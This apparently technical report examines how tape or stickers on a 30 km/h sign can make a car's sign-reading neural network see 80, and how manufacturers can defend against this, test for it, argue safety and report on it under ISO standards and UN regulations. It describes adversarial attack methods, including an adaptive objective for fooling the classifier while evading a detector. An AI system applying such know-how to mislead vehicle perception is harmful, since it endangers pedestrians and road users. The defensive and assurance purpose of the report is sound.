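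Safety measures can help an attacker. A driverless car in doubt normally slows down and stops, and activists in San Francisco relied on this fallback alone when they immobilised driverless taxis by putting traffic cones on them. If a car stops whenever its detector reports a suspicious pattern, anyone who can print such a pattern can stop the car. This pattern is probably easier to design than one that produces a particular false label, because it only has to trigger the detector. On a fast road, stopping may also cause a rear-end collision.

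The rule of obeying the lower limit has this weakness too, because somebody who puts up a false 30 sign on a motorway could make every car that follows the rule slow sharply. So the planner should first stop accelerating, then slow gently while monitoring the traffic behind, then ask a driver or remote operator, and stop the car only if it can no longer drive safely at any speed. The safety team should approve every automatic security response that acts on a moving car, and the security team should try to provoke every fallback.

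### The 30 sign in the two cars

In the car with a supervising driver, the main defences are the map comparison and a confirmation step. When the camera reads 80 and the map lists 30, the display shows 30. If the map has no entry, the car keeps its present speed and asks the driver to confirm the increase. It treats no answer as a refusal, so it doesn't speed up when the driver is looking at a phone and doesn't respond. If the car asks too often, drivers will get irritated and some will confirm without looking. A certified defence against stickers is hard to justify here, because it may need hundreds of network runs to check a number that the driver can read at a glance.

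In the driverless car, the planner should treat any increase in the speed limit as unproven until a second source supports it. With a correct map, the car enters the village street at 30 and reports the mismatch. With an old map that lists the limit as 50, it stays at 50, or slower if its view requires it. Driving at 50 is a much smaller error than driving at 80, but pedestrians in the street still expect cars to do 30.

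Only a correct reading of the digits would bring the car down to 30 in that street. The same is true of temporary limits at roadworks, which a map often lacks. A more robust classifier is worth its drawbacks in these cases. The car could save computing time by running the masking procedure only when a sign contradicts the map or would raise the limit. At one millisecond per run, 666 runs take two thirds of a second, in which a car at 50 km/h travels about 9 metres. If the classifier reads different numbers in the masked pictures, the car has a reason to slow down even though it doesn't know which number is right. If tape larger than the assumed square makes the classifier read 80 in all of them, the car has no such warning and stays at 50.

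## Testing the claim and writing the safety case

Once a manufacturer has chosen its defences, it has to show that the car keeps to a safe speed when somebody puts tape on the 30 sign. The new UN rules for driverless vehicles will require it to submit a safety case, and several voluntary documents describe evidence that could go into one. They leave the manufacturer to decide how reliably the camera must read an altered sign.

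### What the voluntary standards ask for

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), addresses the problem most directly. It adapts the functional safety and SOTIF standards to vehicle parts that use AI. ISO considered it impossible to set detailed requirements for an acceptably low risk, because AI has so many applications and the technology changes so quickly. Each project therefore has to write its own assurance argument. The document provides principles, an example argument in an annex, and guidance on metrics and thresholds, but the manufacturer chooses the values.

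ISO limits the document to undesired behaviour caused by insufficient outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors. No clause or annex has cybersecurity in its title. Pavlitska and colleagues say the document addresses robustness and recommends testing it, so the taped sign can be treated as a robustness problem. The analysis of who might tape the sign, and how, has to follow ISO/SAE 21434.

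ANSI/UL 4600, an American standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision, also relies on a safety case. According to Pavlitska and colleagues, it explicitly identifies adversarial vulnerability as a problem with neural networks and requires rigorous justification of safety claims. It sets no pass mark for robustness. It calls for a cybersecurity plan but leaves the details to other standards.

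ISO/TS 5083, published in April 2025, gives guidance on level 3 and 4 systems. According to the scope statement in the British edition, BSI's *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems*, the document outlines cybersecurity considerations and exempts systems already in operation or development when it was published. One annex applies the ideas of ISO/PAS 8800 to automated driving. Simkin (2023), in *AI and Functional Safety*, gave the draft annex's title as "Safety and cybersecurity for AI", so it is a likely place for guidance on attacks that mislead camera perception.

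ISO/IEC TR 5469 covers AI in safety functions in any industry. It is a technical report, so it contains information but no requirements. It discusses resilience to adversarial and deliberately malicious inputs. For car cameras, it lists six properties, including robustness and domain shift, which is a difference between the training data and the road. It sorts AI technologies by how well existing safety standards fit them. According to ISO, a standard such as ISO 26262 is sufficient for Class I. A network that reads signs is unlikely to qualify for Class I, because it can misread a sign without having a fault, and ISO 26262 does not cover such errors.

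The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers measuring the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 surveys existing methods, and Part 2 covers formal methods, which try to prove that a network's answer stays the same for every input in a region. The user has to choose the region, and the proof holds for both accidental and deliberate changes within it.

| Document | Adversarial inputs | Limit for robustness | Link to cybersecurity |
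|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Come under robustness | Manufacturer chooses and justifies it | Needs a separate analysis under ISO/SAE 21434 |
| ANSI/UL 4600 | Named | Manufacturer argues for it in the safety case | Requires a plan, with details elsewhere |
| ISO/TS 5083 | Probably in the annex on AI | Guidance only | Outlines considerations |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Named | None | General advice, not specific to vehicles |
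| ISO/IEC 24029 | Come under general robustness methods | User chooses it | Supplies methods that either team can use |

Guidance on testing security has lagged behind. In *Update on ISO/SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477*, Wooderson reported in December 2025 that two documents to supplement ISO/SAE 21434 were still in preparation, one on cybersecurity verification and validation and the other on assurance levels and targeted attack feasibility. A target for attack feasibility could give manufacturers a common way to state how hard an attack must be.

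### Machine learning in ISO 21448

ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard, does address deep neural networks, although Pavlitska and colleagues write that neither it nor ISO 26262 explicitly mentions them. In their comparison of standards, they credit ISO 21448 with covering insufficiencies of machine learning.

Annex D.2 of the standard is titled "Implications for Machine Learning", according to Simkin, and ISO/PAS 8800 names that annex and builds on it. The standard's forerunner, ISO (2019), already had one annex on verifying perception systems and another on the implications of off-line training, in which a network learns before the car goes on sale. The claim may still be literally true of the phrase "deep neural networks".

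Annex D of ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) covers machine learning, so a manufacturer cannot excuse an untested sign reader by claiming that the standard ignores the technology. The contents list marks the annex as informative, which means it offers guidance and imposes no requirements. An assessor therefore cannot fail a sign reader solely for departing from it.

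### Writing a requirement that a car can fail

No test can refute the statement that a sign reader is "robust". A testable requirement needs a threat model, operating conditions, a measured quantity and a limit. For ordinary damage, the threat model can be that nobody is trying to deceive the car. The requirement might then read:

*On approaches to worn, dirty or defaced 30 signs that people can still read, at 20 to 60 km/h, by day and by night, the car adopts a higher limit at most once in 10,000 approaches.*

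For the attack, the threat model has to state what the attacker knows and can change:

*An attacker knows the design, including its defences, and can try out patterns on a car of the same model. The attacker may cover up to a tenth of the sign's face with tape or print, but may not alter the car or its map. Under the same operating conditions, no such pattern makes the driverless car exceed 50 km/h in the 30 zone.*

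The 50 km/h limit matches the defences chosen for the driverless car, which holds its previous speed if the map is out of date. For the supervised car, the last sentence could be that no such pattern raises the assisted speed without the driver's confirmation.

These two requirements differ in kind. An average-case requirement limits the failure rate over a distribution. For the sign reader alone it would be

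P(f(x + d) ≠ y) ≤ α,

where engineers draw the pictures x and the changes d at random from the conditions of use, and α is the permitted rate. A worst-case requirement allows no failure for any change in the permitted set:

f(x + d) = y for every d ∈ D.

No practical sign reader meets the worst-case requirement on every picture, so researchers usually report the share of test pictures on which it holds. They can rarely calculate that share exactly, but a proof gives a lower bound, because the label may also be stable in cases the proof cannot cover, and an attack gives an upper bound, because a stronger attack might succeed more often. Saxena and colleagues certified 60.0 per cent of signs against small stickers, and their network read 85.7 per cent correctly when they added computed stickers. If both figures refer to the same signs and stickers, the true worst-case share lies between them.

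A German project shows how an auditor might apply such requirements. *Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility*, a 2023 conference paper by Alagarswamy, Berghoff and colleagues, proposed 50 of them. The team came from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, the car-parts supplier ZF and the testing company TÜV Informationstechnik. In their audit, the auditor first chooses and justifies the parameters, then describes the procedure, and finally gives a verdict of pass or fail.

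They compared ten driving functions and chose a traffic sign assistant for the trial because it was simple to build and attack. The assistant was an ordinary classifier trained on 43 kinds of German sign. One requirement was that it comply with the "allowed worst-case error", which they set at an accuracy above 90 per cent. It failed this requirement in both tests. It classified 79 per cent of 2,580 pictures correctly in simulated heavy rain, and 21 per cent under projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that repeats the fast gradient sign method in small steps.

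Despite the requirement's name, the rain test is an average-case test, since it measures average accuracy over one kind of bad weather. The PGD test searches for the worst case, but only within a limit of 0.3, and the paper doesn't state how it measures the size of a change. Anyone would see the difference if each pixel value may move by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, but hardly anyone would if 0.3 is the length of the whole change, as in randomized smoothing. Alagarswamy and colleagues themselves consider tests against physical attacks more important than this digital one.

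They also present the 90 per cent threshold only as an example and leave experts to justify a real one. It would be a poor threshold for the village street, because a classifier could pass while misreading one sign in ten in the rain. The score would also give a 30 misread as 80 no more weight than a 30 misread as 20. The metric should reflect the harm, for example by measuring how often the system reads a speed limit as higher than it is.

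### How many trials an average-case claim needs

Suppose a test team records n independent approaches without a false limit. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np).

The chance of seeing no failures falls to 5 per cent when np is about 3. A rate above 3/n would therefore have produced at least one failure with a probability of more than 95 per cent, so engineers say the rate is below 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. To support a limit of one in 10,000, the team needs about 30,000 approaches without a failure. If one failure occurs, the bound rises to about 4.7/n and the team needs 47,000 approaches in total. If the team corrects the software after the failure, the count for the new version starts again at zero.

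Test results can easily fail to be independent, because a car takes about 200 pictures of the same sign in one approach. A set of 30,000 pictures may therefore show only 150 signs. If results for pictures of the same sign tend to match, the test supports a rate of 3/150, or one in 50. Repeated approaches to the same sign in the same light have the same problem.

Open-road driving is a slow way to collect trials. If a car meets one defaced limit sign every 1,000 kilometres, a team has to drive 30 million kilometres to encounter 30,000 of them. At an average of 50 km/h, that would take one car about 68 years of continuous driving, or a hundred cars about eight months.

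The team can save most of this distance by testing the camera and the rest of the car separately. It could aim to show that the camera reads at most one defaced sign in 1,000 as a higher limit, which takes 3,000 different signs. It could also aim to show that the map and planner fail to correct at most one false limit in ten, by feeding a false 80 into the software on about 30 randomly chosen streets. If neither test produces a failure, the product of the two bounds is one in 10,000, and both bounds hold together with at least 90 per cent confidence.

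This shortcut assumes that the map is no more likely to be wrong where the camera errs than elsewhere. That may be roughly true when the camera errs because a sign is worn, since a worn sign has usually stood long enough for the map to include it. It is false when an attacker looks for a street with an outdated map.

### Why the bound does not cover an attacker

The 3/n bound holds only for signs sampled the same way as the test signs, but an attacker searches for one that causes a failure. The number of possible tape layouts shows how much this matters.

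Suppose an attacker has four strips of tape of different lengths and can put each in any of 100 positions at any of ten angles. That allows 1,000⁴, or a trillion, layouts. If a million of them make the classifier read 80, a randomly chosen layout has a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding, and a test of 30,000 random layouts will find no failure about 97% of the time. The team can then truthfully report a failure rate below one in 10,000.

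An attacker who can see the classifier's scores can move one strip at a time and keep any move that raises the score for 80. He may succeed after a few thousand attempts, far fewer than a million. The million bad layouts also existed during the team's test, and more random trials would eventually find one, but the attacker's search is faster because it uses the scores, which random sampling ignores.

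The team therefore has to support the worst-case requirement in another way, either by proving it for a limited set D or by having skilled people search for a counterexample. An unsuccessful search is weaker evidence than a proof, but it can cover tape, mirrors and other changes for which no proof exists. The team should report the searchers' time, knowledge and equipment, which are also factors in the attack-potential rating. Without these details, the result can't support a claim about feasibility. An adequate report might state that two experts with full access found nothing in three months.

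### From the model to the test track

Patel and colleagues describe testing under ISO 21448 as a progression through three stages. Software-in-the-loop tests run the driving software in a simulation, hardware-in-the-loop tests run it on the vehicle's own computer, and the last stage tests the whole vehicle. The same progression works for altered signs if the test team carries its best attacks from one stage to the next.

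Testing starts with the network and its defences, where an attempt takes milliseconds. Suppose that a filter g cleans the picture before the classifier f reads it, and that a detector gives each picture an alarm score A. An adaptive attacker who wants the car to read 80 looks for the d ∈ D that minimises

L(f(g(x + d)), 80) + λ · A(x + d).

The first term measures how far the classifier is from outputting 80 after filtering. The second penalises patterns that set off the alarm, and λ is the weight the attacker gives to staying unnoticed. If the defence uses random numbers, the attacker averages over many draws. If the filter contains a step without a useful gradient, such as a median, the attacker can use a smooth approximation to work out how to change the pattern, then test the result on the real filter.

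An attack can also fail because the testers set it up badly. A properly set up attack should succeed more often when it is allowed to change more of the picture or take more steps, and its success rate should approach 100 per cent if it may repaint the whole sign. An attacker with access to the model's internals should do at least as well as one without. In tests by Chen and colleagues, the calculated attack Auto-PGD harmed stop sign detection less than random noise did. They suggest that the task may have limited the attack because it included only one kind of sign. An assessor who sees such a result in a safety case should first check whether the attack was working and whether both methods were allowed to change the picture by the same amount.

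Testers then run the strongest patterns through the complete software, including the tracker and the sign memory, using video from a car approaching the sign. A pattern that fools the classifier in most frames may not fool the complete software, and a brief misreading may persist if it enters the sign memory. Running the same video on the vehicle's computer shows whether the defences finish in time.

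The team can also skip the image and send the planner a camera reading of 80 directly. This is much easier to test completely, because the planner receives a label from a short list instead of one of countless images. Suppose the sign reader can output 15 different limits or none, the map may hold the true limit, a higher one or no entry, and the car may arrive at five different speeds. These make 16 × 3 × 5 = 240 combinations, and a simulator can run all of them after every software change. If the car stays at a safe speed in all of them, it has handled every possible misreading of the sign within that model, including those caused by attacks nobody has invented yet. The team cannot run this test on an end-to-end network that never produces a separate speed limit.

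In a driving simulator, as on the road, the altered sign affects how the car moves, and the car's movement changes how its camera sees the sign. The team can vary the street, light and traffic to look for the combination that produces the most dangerous speed. The ISO (2022) framework for scenario tests gives little help here because it applies to motorways and similar roads and excludes both misuse and cybersecurity.

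Simulated results need to be checked against reality, and a convincing way to do this is to predict the outcome of track tests before running them. If the simulator predicts that a pattern won't fool the camera at 20 metres, but the real camera misreads it at that distance, the team has to correct the simulation before using it to rule out other patterns.

On the track, the team drives the production car past printed signs at normal speeds, in sunlight, at dusk and under headlights. The signs and street layouts should include those on which the system performed worst in simulation. Thirty independent approaches without a misreading show that a particular pattern causes one less than about 10 per cent of the time; three approaches are too few to show much. Somebody outside the development team should design some of the patterns, because developers tend to test the attacks they had in mind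 when they built the defence.

The useful results at this stage describe the vehicle's behaviour, including its highest speed above the true limit, how far it travels at that speed and how long it takes to correct the error. A car could pass every attack test by not moving, so the team should also record how often the defences reject a genuine 80 sign or cause hard braking for no reason.

The supervised car needs a test with ordinary drivers, who should not know that a false limit is coming. The rating C2 assumes that at least 90 per cent of drivers would avoid the harm. By the same statistics as before, the team can claim this with 95 per cent confidence only if 29 drivers in a row avoid it. If the drivers are more attentive than usual because they are in an experiment, the result will be too favourable.

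### A safety case for the sign reader

Test results become a safety case when an argument connects them to a claim about the car. Connected Automated Driving describes the safety case in the UN draft as claims, arguments and supporting evidence. The structure for the driverless car in the village street could look like this.

- Top claim: in the area where the company operates, the car does not create an unreasonable risk by following a false speed limit.
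  - A. Wear, weather and faults rarely make the car adopt a false limit.
    - A1. The camera misreads at most one defaced sign in 1,000 upwards. The evidence is a clean test on 3,000 different signs.
    - A2. A hardware fault cannot change the limit unnoticed. The evidence is the ISO 26262 work to ASIL D.
  - B. An attacker within the stated threat model cannot make the car drive dangerously fast.
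    - B1. The threat model covers the attackers the company has to expect. The evidence is the TARA, a review of published attacks and an outside opinion.
    - B2. No altered sign within the model takes the car above 50 km/h in the 30 zone. The evidence consists of adaptive attacks, any certificates, simulation and track tests.
    - B3. Nobody can alter the map or the software undetected. The evidence is the ISO/SAE 21434 work, including attempted break-ins.
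  - C. The car never raises its speed because of a sign alone. The evidence is the complete set of 240 planner tests and a sample of them on the track.

Claim C supports branch A (safety) because the planner corrects accidental misreadings, and branch B (security) because the planner limits what a successful sticker attack can do. Sharing this evidence saves work, but an error in the planner tests would weaken both branches, so an independent engineer should examine those tests more closely than any others.

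The safety branch also depends on the security branch because the planner can correct a false 80 only if the map is right. A safety engineer may attribute map errors only to old data and survey mistakes, but an intruder could change every entry in a town. The safety branch should therefore cite B3 wherever it relies on the map. Such a citation is one of the fixed points of exchange that Johnson and Kelly propose.

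For the supervised car, the company has to add a claim about the driver. The evidence would be the driver tests, the performance of the driver monitoring and the design of the confirmation step. If the car never speeds up without confirmation, the company can base its argument less on the driver's vigilance and more on the planner. It still has to account for drivers who confirm without looking.

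A good safety case also records what could make it wrong. In this one, the largest doubt concerns B1, because the company chose the limit of a tenth of the sign's face and an attacker could exceed it. Claim C makes that choice less important. Other doubts are whether the 3,000 signs represent those in the operating area, how closely the simulator matches the camera at night, and whether 50 km/h is acceptable in a street where pedestrians expect 30. Perception tests cannot settle the last question, because it is a judgement about risk. The company has to justify the 50 km/h speed against the legal standard or find another way to slow the car.

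UN guidance on writing such cases is unfinished. UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) sets the regulatory text beside explanations and examples. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it covers the structure of the safety case, the credibility of simulations, and the authorities' confirmatory tests, and it introduces no new obligations. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that in September 2026 the working group asked for a revised text to go to WP.29, which may adopt it in March 2027. UN Regulation No. 185 could enter into force about two months earlier, so the first applicants may have to write their safety cases with only draft guidance.

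Confirmatory tests would work well for the altered sign. An authority cannot repeat months of attacks, but it can choose a pattern that the manufacturer has not seen, use the safety case to predict how the car will respond, and drive the car past a sign altered that way. One drive cannot establish a failure rate, but because claim C allows no exceptions, it would be refuted if the car accelerated to 80 even once.

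### Warning signs for an assessor

The age of the attacks in a test report is worth checking early. The fast gradient sign method is more than ten years old and remains popular because it is quick. In Chen and colleagues' tests at close range, it caused an average distance error of 18.34 metres in openpilot, about half the error from Auto-PGD. It was the stronger of the two attacks on stop signs, however, so replacing one old attack with one new attack is not enough. The report should include several methods and at least one attack designed against the defence in the car.

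The threat model may have been written to fit a defence that was already chosen. This is likely if, for example, a certificate covers one square sticker of 20 by 20 pixels and the threat model allows the attacker exactly that. The assessor can ask for the dated TARA and compare it with the threat model. It is also useful to ask about a pattern of two separate strips of tape, which such a certificate does not cover.

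A safety case that quotes only a detector's precision, the share of its reported detections that are real, can conceal how many objects it missed. With random noise in the pictures, Chen and colleagues' detector had a precision of 96 per cent for stop signs. Its recall, the share of the actual signs that it found, was only 63 per cent, so it missed more than a third of them.

Even a complete set of model scores does not show that the vehicle is safe. A model with 99 per cent accuracy misreads one sign in a hundred, and the score does not show whether the car then displays a wrong symbol or drives past a school at 80. The assessor should be able to trace each model result to a measured speed, distance or braking manoeuvre, and should treat any result that covers only the label as evidence about a component.

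Pictures that explain a network's decisions deserve similar caution. Alagarswamy and colleagues required the classifier to base its decision on the sign's figure, colour or shape. They checked 60 pictures of each kind of sign with a method that highlights the areas influencing the decision. The centre of the sign was highlighted, so they judged that the classifier met the requirement. Yet PGD had reduced the same kind of classifier to 21 per cent accuracy. The digits are in the centre, but an attacker would put the tape there too, so the highlighting does not show whether the classifier is reading the sign soundly or is vulnerable to attack.

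The most serious warning may be a single line in the list of assumptions, such as "road signs are free from malicious alteration" or "ISO/SAE 21434 covers security". The assessor should trace that line to the security file and look there for an attack that alters a road sign with tape. If the security team rated the attack's feasibility as very low in the threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) only because it is physical, and so nobody tested it, the safety branch depends on an assumption that neither the safety team nor the security team has evidence for.

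## Keeping the judgment valid after sale

A safety case describes a car, the roads it uses and the attackers its manufacturer expected at the time of approval. Roads change slowly. If fading paint raises the rate of misread signs by 10% a year, the rate takes about seven years to double, and fleet data will show the trend long before then.

A newly published attack can change a car's risk value even when the car stays the same. Suppose a manufacturer argued in its threat analysis that the first attacker would need up to six months to find a sticker that makes the camera read a 30 sign as an 80. With the scores used earlier, that gives 24 points, low feasibility and, for a severe impact, a risk value of 3. If somebody then posts a working pattern online, anyone with a colour printer can copy it, so the score drops to 1 point, the feasibility becomes high and the risk value rises to 5. Breier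 and Hou's rule of rating attacks for a follower would have avoided the jump, but the manufacturer would have had to treat the risk as high from the start.

### Monitoring and yearly reports under UN Regulation No. 155

UNECE requires manufacturers to keep the risk assessment current, to monitor continually for attacks, threats and vulnerabilities, and to check whether existing countermeasures still work against new threats and vulnerabilities. The monitoring must include cars already on the road. Manufacturers must be able to detect attacks from vehicle data and logs while respecting the privacy rights of owners and drivers. If a threat needs a response, they must mitigate it within a "reasonable timeframe", which the regulation does not define.

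A manufacturer that included altered signs in its original assessment therefore has to follow new research on them. If it left them out, it may be monitoring only its servers and vehicle networks, where it won't find the sticker patterns used to alter signs.

At least once a year, or more often if relevant, the manufacturer reports the results to the approval authority or its technical service. It must describe new attacks and confirm that its countermeasures are still effective. For a camera that reads traffic signs, that confirmation means little unless somebody has tested the camera against the attack patterns published since the last report, because a log with no attacks could mean that the car cannot recognise them.

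The authority checks the report and can order the manufacturer to fix a countermeasure that no longer works. If the reporting or the response is insufficient, the authority may withdraw the certificate for the cybersecurity management system. The vehicle approvals that depend on that certificate may then be withdrawn too.

These duties continue until the last car of the type is off the road. In May 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, Germany asked on what legal basis UN regulations can impose duties after production ends, which authority those duties concern, and what happens to vehicle safety if the manufacturer has ceased operations. For level 2 systems, UN Regulation No. 171 requires yearly reports on how the system operates, but only until production stops. An old level 2 car could therefore misread a newly published pattern when only the cybersecurity reports cover the car, or when the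 manufacturer no longer exists to write them.

### Software updates and in-service monitoring

UN Regulation No. 156, which governs software updates, requires a manufacturer to have a certified software update management system, including a process for determining whether an update affects an approved system. The EU rules for driverless vehicles rely on No. 156 and require an identification number that links the software to its approval. If the car does not store this number, the manufacturer must declare the software versions to the authority. After an incident, this record shows which version of the network classified the sign.

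UN Regulation No. 185, which is not yet in force, adds monitoring of how a driverless car behaves. According to Connected Automated Driving, the January 2026 draft requires manufacturers to report "critical and significant occurrences" and vehicles to record safety-relevant data. Sidley reports that the draft also requires the stored data to be protected against unauthorised access and manipulation. S&P Global's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems* confirms that the version adopted in June keeps continuous monitoring and reporting.

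Manufacturers should be able to learn that something is wrong before a crash happens. The European Commission has presented research on safety performance indicators, which include early signs of danger such as near misses. GlobalAutoRegs summarises a test on driving data with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. When driving was ranked by distance to the vehicle ahead, a random crash ranked as more dangerous than a random stretch of normal driving about 88 per cent of the time (a score of 0.883). For time to collision, the figure was about 83 per cent (0.832).

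Neither indicator would reveal a car driving at 80 on an empty village street, because there is nothing ahead for it to hit. A better early sign would be how often the camera reads a higher speed limit than the map lists. In a supervised car that asks the driver to confirm an increase, each refusal is also useful data.

### Which cybersecurity events must be reported

The guidance on No. 185 is meant to clarify which events manufacturers must report. Its draft list of cybersecurity issues included "Safety-relevant ECU compromised" (an ECU is an electronic control unit). A proposal for the July 2026 meeting, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, replaced this with "Any cybersecurity threat identified to safety relevant ECU". It also deleted the entry "ADS control channel manipulated" and required reports to align with No. 155 where that regulation applies.

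A taped sign almost certainly does not count under the first wording, because the control unit is running the software the manufacturer installed and nobody has tampered with its memory or messages. The deleted entry would hardly have helped, since "control channel" more naturally means a link that carries commands to the car.

The second wording requires the manufacturer to report earlier, when it identifies a threat and before anyone has compromised anything. A sticker pattern that works on the production camera fits the broad definition of a threat in UNECE's No. 155 as soon as the manufacturer learns of it. But the threat must still be to the control unit, and the manufacturer can argue that the stickers endanger pedestrians without harming the unit. An authority could reply that the unit's purpose is to supply a correct speed limit, which the stickers prevent. The manufacturer has the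 stronger argument because No. 155 defines cybersecurity narrowly.

The word "any" also creates a difficulty because, read literally, it covers every minor software weakness in every safety-relevant unit. An authority that receives hundreds of such notices may overlook the few that matter.

European aviation's reporting rules focus on information security incidents that cause abnormal system behaviour and may affect safe functioning, according to *EU occurrence reporting rules now include information security* (2026), from the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA. A similar rule for cars, based on effects, could cover a deliberate change to the scene that makes the car behave dangerously, whether or not it harms a control unit. It would have to include suspected cases, since a manufacturer rarely knows within days who altered a sign or why.

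A crash caused by a false speed limit would presumably be reported to the authority anyway, as a safety occurrence, but speeding without a crash might not be, and even a report of it might give no sign of an attack. The July meeting accepted many changes to the guidance, including some on reporting, and the document went to WP.29's session in November 2026. Anyone who wants a ruling on altered signs can also ask a new UN workshop on implementing the regulation. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the workshop first met on 15 October and invited participants to submit questions.

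### A car speeds past a 30 sign

Suppose a driverless taxi passes a 30 km/h sign and drives through the village at 71 km/h. Nobody is hurt, but a resident complains. The taxi's planner takes the speed limit from the camera when there is a reading and from the map when there isn't. The cause could be an attack, a worn sign, a clean sign that the network misread, or a wrong map entry.

The records required by law may be of little help. The EU's 2022 rules, published on EUR-Lex, list 17 kinds of occurrence that a driverless vehicle must record, such as collisions, emergency manoeuvres, failures and some lane changes. The list does not include breaking the speed limit or a disagreement between sign and map. For each occurrence, the vehicle stores its type, the reason, the date, the position, the time to within a second and the software version. The rules do not require camera images. If the taxi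 drove smoothly through the village, its recorder may hold nothing about the street.

No. 155 requires enough forensic data to analyse attempted or successful cyber-attacks. A manufacturer could satisfy a narrow reading of this with network logs. To tell the four causes apart, it needs more:

- the camera's pictures of the sign, before any filter has cleaned them
- the label and scores for each picture, and what the sign memory held
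- the map entry, its version and its source
- the limit that the planner adopted and where it came from
- the software version, hardware fault codes and access logs
- readings of the same sign by other cars in the weeks before and after

The pictures need not take up much space. A crop of 100 by 100 pixels with three one-byte colour values per pixel takes up 30,000 bytes, so 200 crops from one approach come to 6 megabytes before compression. If the car saves them only when a sign raises the limit or contradicts the map, it will rarely save any. Cropping also removes most pedestrians and number plates, which makes the privacy rules easier to meet.

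With these records, the investigation can proceed in four steps.

1. The planner's log shows where the false limit came from. If the map supplied it and the camera gave no reading, the map was wrong. The team still has to find out why the camera missed the sign, since an attacker can hide a sign as well as change its meaning.
2. If the camera supplied the limit, the team runs the stored pictures through the same software version again. A result of 30 where the car logged 80 suggests a hardware fault or an intruder, so the functional safety and cybersecurity teams both take part.
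3. If the software returns 80 again, the team digitally removes any marks from the sign in the pictures. If the answer changes to 30, the marks caused the error. If it stays at 80, the network has misread a clean sign, unless the pictures show glare or stripes from a lamp.
4. To separate wear from intent, somebody has to examine the sign before the road authority cleans it. Pictures from other cars show whether the marks developed over months or appeared in one night. The team also compares them with published patterns and with signs in other streets.

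The last step may not give a certain answer. Suppose that one in 100,000 taped signs is the work of an attacker whose pattern succeeds half the time, and that randomly placed tape produces an 80 once in a million cases. For a taped sign that the camera has read as 80, the odds of attack to accident are then

(1/100,000 × 1/2) / (1/1,000,000) = 5,

or five to one in favour of an attack. If only one taped sign in a million is the work of an attacker, the odds become two to one in favour of an accident. Nobody knows the true proportion. Finding the same pattern on a second sign would be far better evidence than either calculation.

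| Cause | Evidence that points to it | Who investigates | If the company gets it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Marks appear suddenly, removing them restores the 30, and the pattern occurs elsewhere | Cybersecurity traces the pattern, SOTIF handles the repair, police look for the person | Filed as wear: workers clean one sign and the pattern still works in other streets |
| Worn sign | Damage grows over months and removing it restores the 30 | SOTIF, with the road authority | Filed as an attack: the company waits for the police while its cars misread other worn signs |
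| Model error | The software misreads a clean sign again when rerun | SOTIF and the perception developers | Filed as a map error: staff correct one entry and the network misreads the next sign |
| Map error | The planner's log names the map as the source | Map team, with cybersecurity checking for tampering | Filed as a model error: the company retrains the network and the map stays wrong |

A wrong label can also cause later errors. If the company records an attack as wear, its next yearly report under Regulation No. 155 will omit the attack. If staff add the pictures to the training data and label the taped sign as something to ignore, they help the attacker, as in Dede and colleagues' example of the "SHOP" boards.

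As a first response, the operator can set a fixed limit of 30 for that street in every car on the same day, without waiting for a label. This removes the danger there under all four explanations, provided that the planner gives the fixed limit priority over both the sign and the map.

### When retraining reopens the approval

Retraining can change millions of a network's parameters while the network's description in the approval file stays the same. Under UN Regulation No. 155, the manufacturer must notify the approval authority of every modification that affects the vehicle type's cybersecurity performance or the required documentation. The authority then decides whether the existing approval still covers the vehicle. If it has doubts, it can assess the vehicle further and ask for a new test report.

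Under No. 155, a manufacturer with a more thorough risk assessment can have more changes to report. If the assessment treats altered signs as a threat and the classifier as a countermeasure, retraining the classifier changes that countermeasure and its test results, so the manufacturer has to notify the authority. If the assessment never mentioned altered signs, the same retraining could pass as a routine improvement.

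The retraining may also affect the approval of the driving system, because reading signs is part of obeying the speed limit. No. 156 requires the manufacturer to check for such effects, but it is harder to decide how large a change must be to need a new assessment. The UN group working on No. 185 has listed "system updates and thresholds" for the second phase of its work, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The group's draft proposals are due by January 2029.

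Until then, a manufacturer can use the safety case to judge an update. The 240 planner tests remain valid if the planner is unchanged and the new network still chooses from the same list of limits. The manufacturer must repeat the test on 3,000 worn signs and the search for successful attacks, because retraining may remove one weakness and add another. For example, Chen and colleagues' distance network became much worse at long range after adversarial training. A sensible rule would be to ask the authority for a new assessment whenever an update changes the threat model, the operating conditions or a claimed limit, or worsens any safety result.

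The published pattern still works during this testing, so the manufacturer can first send out a small update that prevents a sign from raising the speed unless the map supports it. This update is also a software change under No. 156, but the manufacturer can run the complete set of planner tests on it in a simulator before release.

Old and new cars may need different networks, for instance if the manufacturer has since fitted a better camera. Under the EU rules, authorities can separately approve software for cars already registered, and should avoid repeating tests where possible. A proposal from May 2026 would extend this option to 13 UN regulations, according to GlobalAutoRegs. In September, the UN working party on automated vehicles adopted amendments on software identification and updates for UN Regulations Nos. 155 and 156.

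### Proposals from the Netherlands, Japan and the United Kingdom

The Dutch proposal for an AI management system would change how authorities treat retraining. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the October 2026 presentation, one stated advantage is that model updates would not need re-approval. The system would sit beside the existing management systems for safety, cybersecurity and software updates, and would also cover monitoring in use.

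That would let a manufacturer respond to a published sticker pattern within days, but an authority might never examine the updated network that reads the signs. The idea would be easier to accept if the authority approved a fixed set of tests in advance, including attacks the manufacturer had not seen, and required every new version to pass them before release.

Japan's paper on end-to-end driving models identifies poor reproducibility as a concern, which would affect the second step of the investigation. If the same pictures do not reliably produce the same driving, a rerun cannot show whether the car or the scene was at fault. The log may also contain no separate reading of 80. Investigators could still remove the tape from the pictures and see whether the model drives more slowly, but they would need many runs.

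Japan lists less dependence on high-definition maps among the benefits of end-to-end models, since it lowers the cost of deployment. But if the car also gives up the speed limits stored in the map, it loses its main check against misreading the taped sign as 80. Japan proposes to identify the issues first, then discuss possible requirements specific to end-to-end systems, and then amend the text.

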